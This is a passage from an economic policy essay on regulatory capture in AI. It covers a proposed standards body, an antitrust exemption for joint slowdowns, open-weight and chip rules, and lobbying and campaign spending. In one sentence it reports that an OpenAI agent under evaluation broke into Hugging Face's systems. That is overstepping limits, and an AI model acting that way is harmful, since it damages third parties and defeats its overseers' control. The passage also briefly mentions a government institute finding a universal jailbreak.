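| Government supervisor | Federal, not specified further | The SEC, according to Bloomberg | None |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Undecided in July | Not announced |
| Power to stop a release | None at first, then compulsory tests | Undecided in July | Not announced |

The companies first asked for a body backed by the state, and that request is better evidence of their motives than the final plan. Stigler would expect it, since only the state can keep a rival off the market. But they may equally have wanted federal backing because voluntary rules would not restrain a careless competitor. Without that backing, the new authority can't exclude anyone by itself. It could still become a barrier if large customers or insurers insisted on its certificate, or if Congress later gave its standards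 legal force.

### An antitrust exemption

Antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so a joint slowdown carries a legal risk. On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would reduce that risk. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* similarly argues that American companies aren't working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

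Section 3 of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information and assistance about certain risks, including theft by hostile states, help with weapons and the loss of human control. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before starting such a slowdown, but would not need its approval.

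The bill contains real safeguards. The agreement's exclusive purpose would have to be reducing the risk, and at most an insubstantial part of it could serve any other aim. If sued, the companies would have to prove that the agreement met these conditions. Customers could still sue over conduct outside the exemption.

Other provisions are weaker. The bill rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but only in the part about sharing information. A plain agreement on prices would surely fail the exclusive-purpose test. A joint refusal to supply models to a company that skipped a safety test might pass it, even though that is a boycott. The government would keep the companies' notices secret from the public. If an agreement met the exclusive-purpose test, the attorney general could stop it only by showing that it would probably increase the risks from AI. Showing harm to customers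 would not be enough.

The exclusive-purpose test is hard to apply because a sincere slowdown and a cartel can have the same effect on profits. For example, two developers might each be able to spend $4 billion to release their next model six months sooner. If only one does, it takes $6 billion of profit from the other.

| | Rival waits | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | $0 | −$6 billion |
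| Developer speeds up | +$2 billion | −$4 billion |

The amounts are the developer's gain or loss. Whatever the rival does, the developer is $2 billion better off speeding up, so both speed up and each loses $4 billion. An agreement to wait six months would save each of them that money. It would also give researchers time to make the models safer if they are dangerous, but customers would wait for nothing if they are harmless. The companies save the same amount in either case, so no one can tell from their profits whether the agreement gave researchers useful time or only made customers wait.

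### Is it a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown by accusing the leading companies of forming a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies writing the rules and deciding how fast the technology should advance. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, spoke of "cartel-like policy" in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

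Cohere competes with the companies Gomez criticised, and sells AI to banks, telephone companies and defence ministries. Hassabis's framework would exempt Cohere's models from review if they fell below the benchmarks, but he also expected the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. A bank choosing between suppliers might prefer one with the title, much as websites seem to have preferred Google after the GDPR. Gomez therefore has a commercial reason to object even to an honest standards body, though his objection may still be right.

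Hassabis argues that the body is needed because companies and countries are locked in a race that is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. He told Axios that regulation needed to be more systematic (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The payoffs above support him in part, since a company that slows down alone loses money and may not make anyone safer.

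A voluntary cartel of AI companies would be fragile. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubted that AI companies could imitate the oil exporters that jointly limit production, because technology executives are too competitive and Mark Zuckerberg does not want to take part. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and Chinese developers would have time to catch up and take their customers. The cartel charge is therefore much stronger against the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan, which would also cover those developers, than against a voluntary agreement.

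Gomez compared the proposal with credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. In 1975 the SEC gave three agencies an official status and published no criteria for anyone else to obtain it. He pointed out that there were still three 25 years later, although the SEC had admitted others in between and mergers had brought the total back to three. The borrowers paid for their own ratings, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave their highest grade to securities built on risky mortgages. His example combines a closed market with an evaluator that depends on the companies it evaluates, the two things critics fear in an AI standards body.

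A strict rating agency lost business because borrowers who disliked its rating could try another agency. A single standards body would not have this problem if every frontier developer had to pay it. The problem would return if developers could choose among competing auditors, which may happen under the Standards Authority, since it would reportedly certify outside auditors.

AI differs from broking in ways that make FINRA a less reassuring model than it looks. Thousands of brokerage firms pay for FINRA, so few can threaten its budget. If five developers split the cost of an AI body equally, each could threaten to withdraw a fifth of its funding. An industry representative on the board might also learn what a rival's unreleased model could do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so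 an AI body would have more room than a financial regulator to be wrong or lenient.

The law is also an obstacle, because Congress has expressly allowed only the SEC to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them (Fortune, 2026). That probably explains why the Treasury-backed plan included a stock market regulator.

### Neutral money and public majorities

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that AI companies should not pay for writing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment instead. This division makes financial sense because a government or a group of foundations could afford $20 million a year for forty specialists at $500,000 each, whereas large-scale testing needs far more computing than either is likely to buy.

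Accounting offers a precedent, which Gadinis (2026) describes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Professional bodies founded an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards. It remained a club until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

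Widespread adoption doesn't prove that the standards are good, and companies still choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. The history also depended on an outsider that could withhold recognition the committee wanted. The Standards Authority will have no government supervisor with that power, although European regulators or large customers might refuse to recognize it. Sunstein's epistemic capture could persist even if the companies paid nothing, because most people who can test frontier models work for AI companies, or may hope to, and they would bring their beliefs with them.

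To limit industry influence, FINRA has more public members than industry representatives on its board. Hassabis proposed including independent experts and people from the open-source community, but he didn't promise them a majority. Even with a public majority of six to five, industry can win a vote if one public member sides with it in the hope of a consulting contract. The Council on Foreign Relations article describes a related worry about FINRA, "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest shift over time and move the board away from public priorities. Long terms and a ban on later work for the companies would help, but they would also deter some of the best candidates.

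### Competing regulators or government standards

Another way to limit capture is to have several private regulators instead of one. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed such a regulatory market in 2019. The government would set required results, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. R Street's preference for standards bodies and insurers is a looser version of the same idea.

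Competition could reduce the influence of any one group of experts, but it could also recreate the problem of the rating agencies, since developers would prefer a lenient regulator. The government would have to notice the leniency and withdraw that regulator's licence. It could do this for common harms, such as bad medical advice, because errors would soon show up in the data. Leniency about catastrophic risks would be harder to detect because catastrophes are rare. If a strict regulator's clients had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year and a lenient regulator's clients had a 1 in 100 chance, the lenient regulator would still have a 95 per cent chance of a spotless record after five years. Insurers would face the same shortage of evidence.

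A government could instead write the standards itself, and some already do much of the necessary testing. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that the United States evaluates models through the Commerce Department and has run a classified benchmarking process since June. Public employees don't need the companies' money, but they still rely on their knowledge, which is presumably why the White House sent its draft standards to the developers first. They also answer to politicians. Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore relax a standard for a friendly company or tighten it for an unfriendly one.

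Laffont and Tirole worried that an overseer might not report what it finds, and the record of government testers is more encouraging on this point. Gadinis recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, discovered a universal jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards that works for almost any request) and published the result. The institute depends on companies' goodwill for access, so it had a reason to keep quiet. But published findings are a biased sample, because outsiders can't count the discoveries that a tester suppresses.

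## Rules that bear on rival products: open-weight models, foreign models and chips

Stigler's list of the benefits an industry may seek from the state included action against substitutes and in favour of complements. He thought the railways had obtained action against a substitute when states limited the weight of trucks. Applied to AI, his theory predicts that companies selling closed models, which customers can use only through a service the seller controls, will favour rules that burden open-weight and foreign models. It also predicts that companies selling what people use with a model, such as chips, cloud capacity and applications, will resist any rule that shrinks the market.

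### Who gains when a customer switches

The prediction assumes that open models are substitutes for closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace, where the market shares of the two kinds rose and fell with their relative prices and abilities, as expected of competing products. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

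Suppose a hospital buys a billion tokens a month from a closed developer at $10 per million, of which $3 pays for computing. The hospital spends $10,000 a month, and the developer keeps $7,000 after computing costs. A cloud company then offers an open-weight model at $4 per million, of which $3 again pays for computing. The hospital switches and, because the price is lower, doubles its use, so it now spends $8,000 a month. The closed developer loses its $7,000, while spending on computing rises from $3,000 to $6,000. A rule against the open model would reverse both changes, so the closed developer and the chip maker have opposite interests in it.

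Many companies are harder to classify. Google sells closed models, but it also sells cloud capacity and designs its own chips, and both Google and OpenAI have published some open-weight models. An analyst can make capture theory fit Google's position on a rule by waiting to see that position before deciding which of the company's businesses matters most.

### Duties that an open-weight developer can't meet

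A closed developer can look for suspicious requests, close an account, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, train away its safeguards and share the result, and the developer may never know. A closed developer can therefore meet a duty to monitor use, shut down a model or control modified versions at some expense, while the same duty is close to a ban for an open developer.

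California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models themselves, found that some members considered such a "kill switch" incompatible with open release. However, legislators had limited the duty in the final bill to copies under the developer's control. Some members also thought that companies published weights partly to make AI laws pointless, since nobody can enforce a rule against a file that thousands of people already have.

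The safety argument starts from the same facts. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei said that open-weight models potentially carry more risk because developers can't easily guard them or monitor their use, and can't withdraw them. Suppose a developer discovers a month after release that its model gives real help to someone making a pathogen. If the model is closed, the developer can block those answers the same day, but if the weights are open, it can only publish a safer version and hope that people with bad intentions adopt it. As in the case for licensing, that justifies more care before release, regardless of who profits from the delay.

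Supporters of open models also argue that openness improves safety, because more people can test a model and repair its weaknesses. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) describes a case from that July, when an OpenAI agent under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face said it had tried to defend itself with closed models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish the defenders from the attackers. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead. One incident can't show which kind of model is safer overall, but it suggests that restricting open models would harm security as well as competition.

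Capture and safety can both explain stricter treatment of open weights, so a rule's details are better evidence of its purpose than its general direction. A rule written for safety should exempt weak open models because they can do little harm, while one written to protect closed developers would also cover cheap, harmless models, since those take customers too.

Even a test that applies to every developer can favour closed ones. If a closed developer's model has a dangerous ability, the developer can tell the examiner that its staff will watch for misuse. An open developer can't offer that assurance, so its model has to be safe in anyone's hands. That may be the right standard, but closed developers would still profit from it. The EU's Code of Practice is more accommodating to open developers. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), it recognises that they can't easily monitor their models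 after release, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

### Europe's open-source exemption

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model released under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most documentation duties, though it must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is above the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, so it would not normally qualify, even if its developer gave it away. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) adds that a developer loses the exemption if it makes money from the model.

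In July 2023 Hugging Face, the code-hosting company GitHub and non-profit organisations including Creative Commons jointly asked legislators to protect open-source development. That November the French, German and Italian governments went further, proposing codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most general models. The French developer Mistral, whose advisers included the former digital minister Cédric O, had argued for regulating applications instead of models. The agreement reached in December kept binding duties for general-purpose models but exempted open ones from much of the paperwork, the kind of compromise Peltzman's model predicts.

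Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its most capable model as closed. The open-source exemption didn't help that model. But Mistral's broader request, to leave models themselves unregulated, would have helped its closed products as much as its open ones. Stigler would have noticed that the public case for this request relied on openness, even though the request wasn't limited to open models.

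Companies also have reason to lobby over the definition of "open". R Street warns that they can use their technical knowledge to shape legal categories so that compliance costs fall on others. Singapore's framework, for example, expects open-source developers to provide all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model from scratch. Meta has not done that for its Llama models. A law that copied Singapore's definition would exclude them from any exemption for open models, while a small academic project that published everything would qualify.

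In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's position by noting that, unlike closed developers, it didn't rely on selling access to models for its income. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. That month Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, while Mistral reportedly committed to it. Both companies were known for open weights and the Code made the same allowances for both, so their reliance on open models can't explain why they disagreed.

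### OpenAI on Chinese models

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, described the Chinese developer DeepSeek in the submission as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He sorted countries into three tiers, with China and its allies in the lowest, and suggested security requirements for data centres in the top tier. These could include a ban on Chinese equipment and on Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks. He also wrote that any controls on model weights should favour the spread of American models over Chinese ones.

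This is close to what Stigler would expect from a company facing a free substitute. The reasons OpenAI gave justify the ban only in part. Lehane warned that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over users' data on demand. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but a data centre can run a downloaded copy without sending DeepSeek anything, and that version competes most directly on price. OpenAI's second reason, that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, does apply to downloaded copies. Such manipulation would matter a great deal in a power grid.

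OpenAI didn't ask for limits on open models in general. It called open versus closed models "a false choice" and wanted open models to be readily available in friendly countries. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also warned about DeepSeek in its response to the White House.

### The open letter of July 2026

After the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) placed the two companies on one side and researchers, startups and advocates of open models on the other. It noted that closed developers stood to benefit from more scrutiny of open weights. In August, Sacks accused Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet (Fortune, 2026).

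Two days after the Axios story, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, circulated a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging Washington not to restrict open models. Its 25 original signatories fit the prediction well. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware, Microsoft rents out computing, Box, Replit and ServiceNow sell applications, and Meta and Mistral publish models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories.

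Over the following weekend, OpenAI and Google also signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model on which all three companies still depended. OpenAI and Google had taken a position against their interest as sellers of closed models. But signing takes little effort, and refusing may have harmed them more once so many customers and partners had signed. Their signatures alone don't show whether their support was genuine, a question Fortune (2026) raised.

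Amodei replied three days after the letter that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He saw no use in banning American companies from using Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be criminals. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but that this had never been his goal. His stated view on this point runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, and he gave it while the government was considering restrictions.

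The three measures Amodei preferred are more convenient for Anthropic. The Next Web (2026) lists them as export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Stopping distillation would remove one of the cheapest ways for a rival to catch up. Each measure also has a plausible safety purpose, so his support is consistent with both commercial interest and concern for safety.

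### Chips

Export controls on chips divide Anthropic from Nvidia, its strategic partner. In September 2026 Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, reports that the association had asked Congress to remove three bills from the annual defence legislation:

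- The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review export licences for advanced chips bound for hostile countries.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips, to prevent smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Nvidia's interest is plain, since China used to be one of its largest markets. Anthropic benefits from controls because they slow down its Chinese competitors. They may also make its computing cheaper, because chips that can't go to China have to be sold elsewhere. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on chips would save $500 million if losing Chinese buyers lowered prices by 5 per cent. However, Anthropic was also opposing a partner whose chips it needs.

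Both sides also appeal to the national interest. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips, because it makes too few itself. The association replies that the bills would weaken American technology in world markets. In the bootleggers-and-Baptists model, the Baptists are Heritage Action and American Compass, conservative groups that supported the bills.

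OpenAI and Google also face Chinese competition and need huge numbers of chips, yet they belonged to an association that lobbied against the controls. Google's chip and cloud businesses may explain its position. OpenAI's position is harder to explain, because it had endorsed export controls in 2025 to protect America's lead. A trade association's letter is weak evidence of what each member wants, although the association's spokesperson told Curi that its members agreed.

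### Nvidia and the warnings about risk

If AI companies slowed down together, they would probably buy fewer chips for a while. Two days after Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a conference in Los Angeles that predictions of catastrophe were irresponsible and "not grounded on science", The Straits Times reported. He also put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reports that he preferred existing laws to new regulation.

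Stigler would expect a chip maker to take this position. Huang thought the AI leaders must have "ulterior reasons" for their warnings, according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. One could dismiss his own view on the same grounds, since he sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, but neither his income nor theirs is evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Huang had been milder a few weeks earlier, in August, when he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Nvidia sold chips in both months, so its line of business can't by itself explain the change. Supporting caution may have carried little risk for him before a slowdown became a serious proposal. He may also have objected specifically to predictions of extinction.

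### How often interest predicts the position

The table compares these positions with what each company's main business would lead one to expect.

| Company and position | Main business affected | Does the position suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025: keep some Chinese models out of allied data centres | Closed models | Yes |
| OpenAI, July 2026: signs the letter for open weights | Closed models | **No** |
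| Google, July 2026: signs the letter | Closed models, cloud and chips | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026: rejects a ban on Chinese open models | Closed models | **No** |
| Anthropic, July 2026: test capable open and closed models alike | Closed models | Yes |
| Anthropic, September 2026: supports chip export controls | Closed models | Yes, apart from the strain with Nvidia |
| Meta and Mistral, July 2026: sign the letter | Products built on open models | Yes |
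| Nvidia, August 2026: laboratories should slow down if they feel out of control | Chips | **No** |
| Nvidia, September 2026: its trade association opposes export controls | Chips | Yes |
| Nvidia, September 2026: rejects warnings and new AI regulation | Chips | Yes |

If Google is left out, the prediction is right in six of nine cases. Companies choosing their positions by coin toss would match it in six or more cases about a quarter of the time. These are also the disputes that made the news, and several involve the same companies, so they are not nine independent tests.

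A proper test would have to fix its predictions in advance. One group of researchers would read many bills, without knowing who supported them, and estimate how each would affect the profits of each company, based on where its revenue comes from. A second group would score every company's position on every bill, from −1 for opposition to +1 for support. They could then estimate

position of company *i* on bill *j* = *aᵢ* + *cⱼ* + *b* × (expected effect of bill *j* on company *i*'s profit)

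Here *aᵢ* allows for a company that likes or dislikes regulation in general, and *cⱼ* allows for a bill that nearly everyone likes or dislikes. If commercial interest matters, *b* should be positive. The study would be better if the researchers gave more weight to proposed amendments and lobbying spending than to signatures on open letters. It would also help to record silence, since a company may keep quiet when its interest and its public image conflict.

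Even a clearly positive *b* might not reflect commercial interest. A company whose founders believe that powerful models are dangerous may keep its own models closed and support restrictions on open ones because of that belief. Companies that change their business could help separate the two explanations. If Meta came to earn most of its AI revenue from closed models and then turned against open ones, with no new evidence of danger, the commercial explanation would become much more convincing.

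Researchers have not run such a test. The European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI asked organisations to rate the importance of various compulsory requirements from 1 to 5. Businesses based in the EU gave an average rating of about 4.2, and non-governmental organisations about 4.7. Technology companies didn't differ detectably from other businesses, but the figures don't separate sellers of closed models from sellers of open models or chips, and the consultation took place before most of these products existed.

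*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It sorted the commenters into six types and recorded the evidence each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other organisations in comments of equal length, which counts somewhat against the idea that industry overwhelms officials with technical material. But the study didn't record which policies a comment supported, and its categories would group Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta together as businesses.

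## Lobbying, campaign money and expertise: how influence is measured

Stigler thought that an industry gets regulation by offering votes and resources. AI companies have few employees and therefore few votes to offer, which leaves money and expertise. American law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying, and political committees to report what they spend on elections, but it is much harder to find out what the money changed.

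### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government report their spending every quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, adds up the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The three spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

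The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic, but their spending has grown less. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the same period, much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company.

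These totals are less exact than they look. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that the two developers spent $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone had outspent Nvidia. POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million for all three companies in that quarter, which would leave $2.9 million for Nvidia. Anthropic would then have spent nearly all of the $3.17 million and OpenAI almost nothing, which is hard to believe. Double counting may be the cause, because a company's own report usually includes its payments to outside lobbying firms, and those firms also report the same money.

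The reports also leave out most of what a researcher studying capture would want to know. A company lists the bills and subjects it lobbied on, but doesn't have to say whether it supported a bill or how much it spent on each. Meta's $5.9 million could have gone on lobbying about child safety, privacy or data centres. Federal reports also omit state lobbying in California, New York and Illinois, where legislators passed the laws on frontier models.

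European figures have similar gaps. In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl added up the declarations in the EU's lobbying register and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Its lobbyists had increased from the equivalent of 699 full-time staff to 890. These totals cover the whole industry, including companies that sell phones and online advertising, so they don't show the AI share.

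Technology companies spend little on lobbying compared with what is at stake. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate they would spend $80 million in a year, far less than 0.1 per cent of Google's revenue alone. The totals could mean that influence is cheap, or that lobbying achieves so little that companies see no reason to spend more.

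### Two campaign networks

Much more money went into the congressional elections of November 2026. Most of it passed through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two networks with opposite aims spent most of that sum, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

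| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state AI laws | Stronger safety rules |
| Main known backers | The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic, through an affiliated non-profit; several of its employees |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races by 22 October |
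| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

The spending figures come from *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a Citation Needed tracker run by the writer Molly White.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the non-profit parent of the Public First committees. Anthropic (2026) states that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". This restriction matters less than it seems to, because an organisation that can pay for education with one donor's money can put all the money from a donor who sets no conditions into campaigns. Separately, Dario Amodei gave $1 million directly to the super PACs, and five other Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million, according to Citation Needed.

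Outsiders can't trace the rest of the money. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), but the law doesn't require it to name its donors. Build American AI, a similar group affiliated with Leading the Future, doesn't disclose its donors or how much it has raised.

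The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary in New York City in June over Bores, a state legislator who had helped write the RAISE Act. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that the networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of the $50.7 million they spent in all the primaries. Other committees also supported Bores, and Fortune (2026) put total spending in support of him at $19 million. He lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote.

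After that, both networks grew more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Among these races, Leading the Future spent the most on the South Carolina Senate seat, with about $5 million going to support the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat, but a Republican it had supported in an Alabama primary lost in November (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

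Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI money, because Democrats did well across the country and half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans.

### What a victory is worth

Committees often publish the share of their candidates who won, but they can raise that share by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this problem in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the likely winners, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

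A better measure would multiply two things:

value of a campaign = change in the chance of winning × difference between the candidates on AI policy

If Leading the Future's $8.2 million cut Bores's chances from 50 per cent to 30 per cent, that would be a large effect for any campaign. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, Fortune reported. The difference between the two candidates on AI policy was therefore close to zero, and so was the value of the spending, at least for that seat.

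Leading the Future may have wanted to frighten other legislators instead. If a member of Congress drops a bill because the committee might otherwise spend $8 million against them in the next primary, the committee has gained influence without spending anything in that member's district. That influence would not appear in spending records, much as harm arises in Laffont and Tirole's model without any official taking a favour. But the threat depends on reputation. White argues that Fairshake's losses have made lawmakers less afraid of it, and the same probably applies to Leading the Future, which ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

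Stigler's theory could explain the poor results. He expected industries to win when voters had no reason to pay attention. By November voters were paying attention to AI, especially to data centres. Stan noted that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. An industry with an unpopular product should do better in committee than in an election, so election results may be a poor measure of its influence over the text of a bill.

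### Why a divided industry spends more

Public First's $23.3 million is on the side of regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, the head of an AI safety group, was wrong to complain in POGO's article that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". A fight between two parts of an industry can push spending up while making it less likely that either gets its way, so rising expenditure is not always a sign of increasing capture, though critics often treat it as one.

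A simple model by the economist Gordon Tullock shows why. In it, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Suppose an AI law is worth $100 million to the companies that want it. If their only opponent is a charity with $1 million to spend, they do best by spending $9 million, which gives them a 90 per cent chance. If their opponents are other AI companies with $100 million at stake, each side does best by spending $25 million.

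| | Opponent is a small charity | Opponent is the other half of the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in favour spend | $9 million | $25 million |
| Opponents spend | $1 million | $25 million |
| Total | $10 million | $50 million |
| Chance that the companies in favour win | 90% | 50% |

Total spending is five times as high in the second case, although the companies asking for the law are much less likely to get it. Ranking issues by total spending is therefore a poor way to find capture. Issues on which companies agree and hardly anyone else takes part deserve more suspicion.

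Companies on opposite sides of one question can be allies on another. Anthropic and OpenAI's president supported rival networks, but both companies wanted antitrust relief for a joint slowdown. Lobbying reports don't separate money spent on shared aims from money spent on fighting each other. A divided industry can also narrow the choice of policies. If one rich group wants safety rules that suit its members and another wants almost no rules, a proposal that neither likes, such as strict liability for every developer, will have no comparably rich sponsor. Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic's proposals would benefit its business, and the existence of Leading the Future would not reassure them.

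### People who change sides

Companies also gain influence by hiring officials, and governments hire from companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's equivalent as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year. In the other direction, Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded a research group and then became head of AI safety at the US institute. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run Public First's party-aligned arms.

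To calculate how often officials join the AI companies they dealt with, a researcher would need more than a list of names. They would need to know how many officials worked on AI, how many left, and how many of those went to such companies. A government could avoid such moves by hiring nobody with experience of frontier models, but it would then depend entirely on the companies to explain their models.

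Research on other industries suggests that the revolving door between government and private employers has two effects. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for an American senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office, although they knew as much about policy as before. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who later moved to private firms had generally been more aggressive in enforcing the law. A lawyer can impress a future employer by winning difficult cases. An AI evaluator might do the same by finding a flaw that everyone else had missed, so the prospect of a job need not discourage evaluators from reporting problems.

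### Asking experts and reading the news

Spending records don't capture conversations over dinner, so other researchers have used interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking how the industry exerts influence and what capture would look like.

| Channel of influence | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
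| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example by funding research | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

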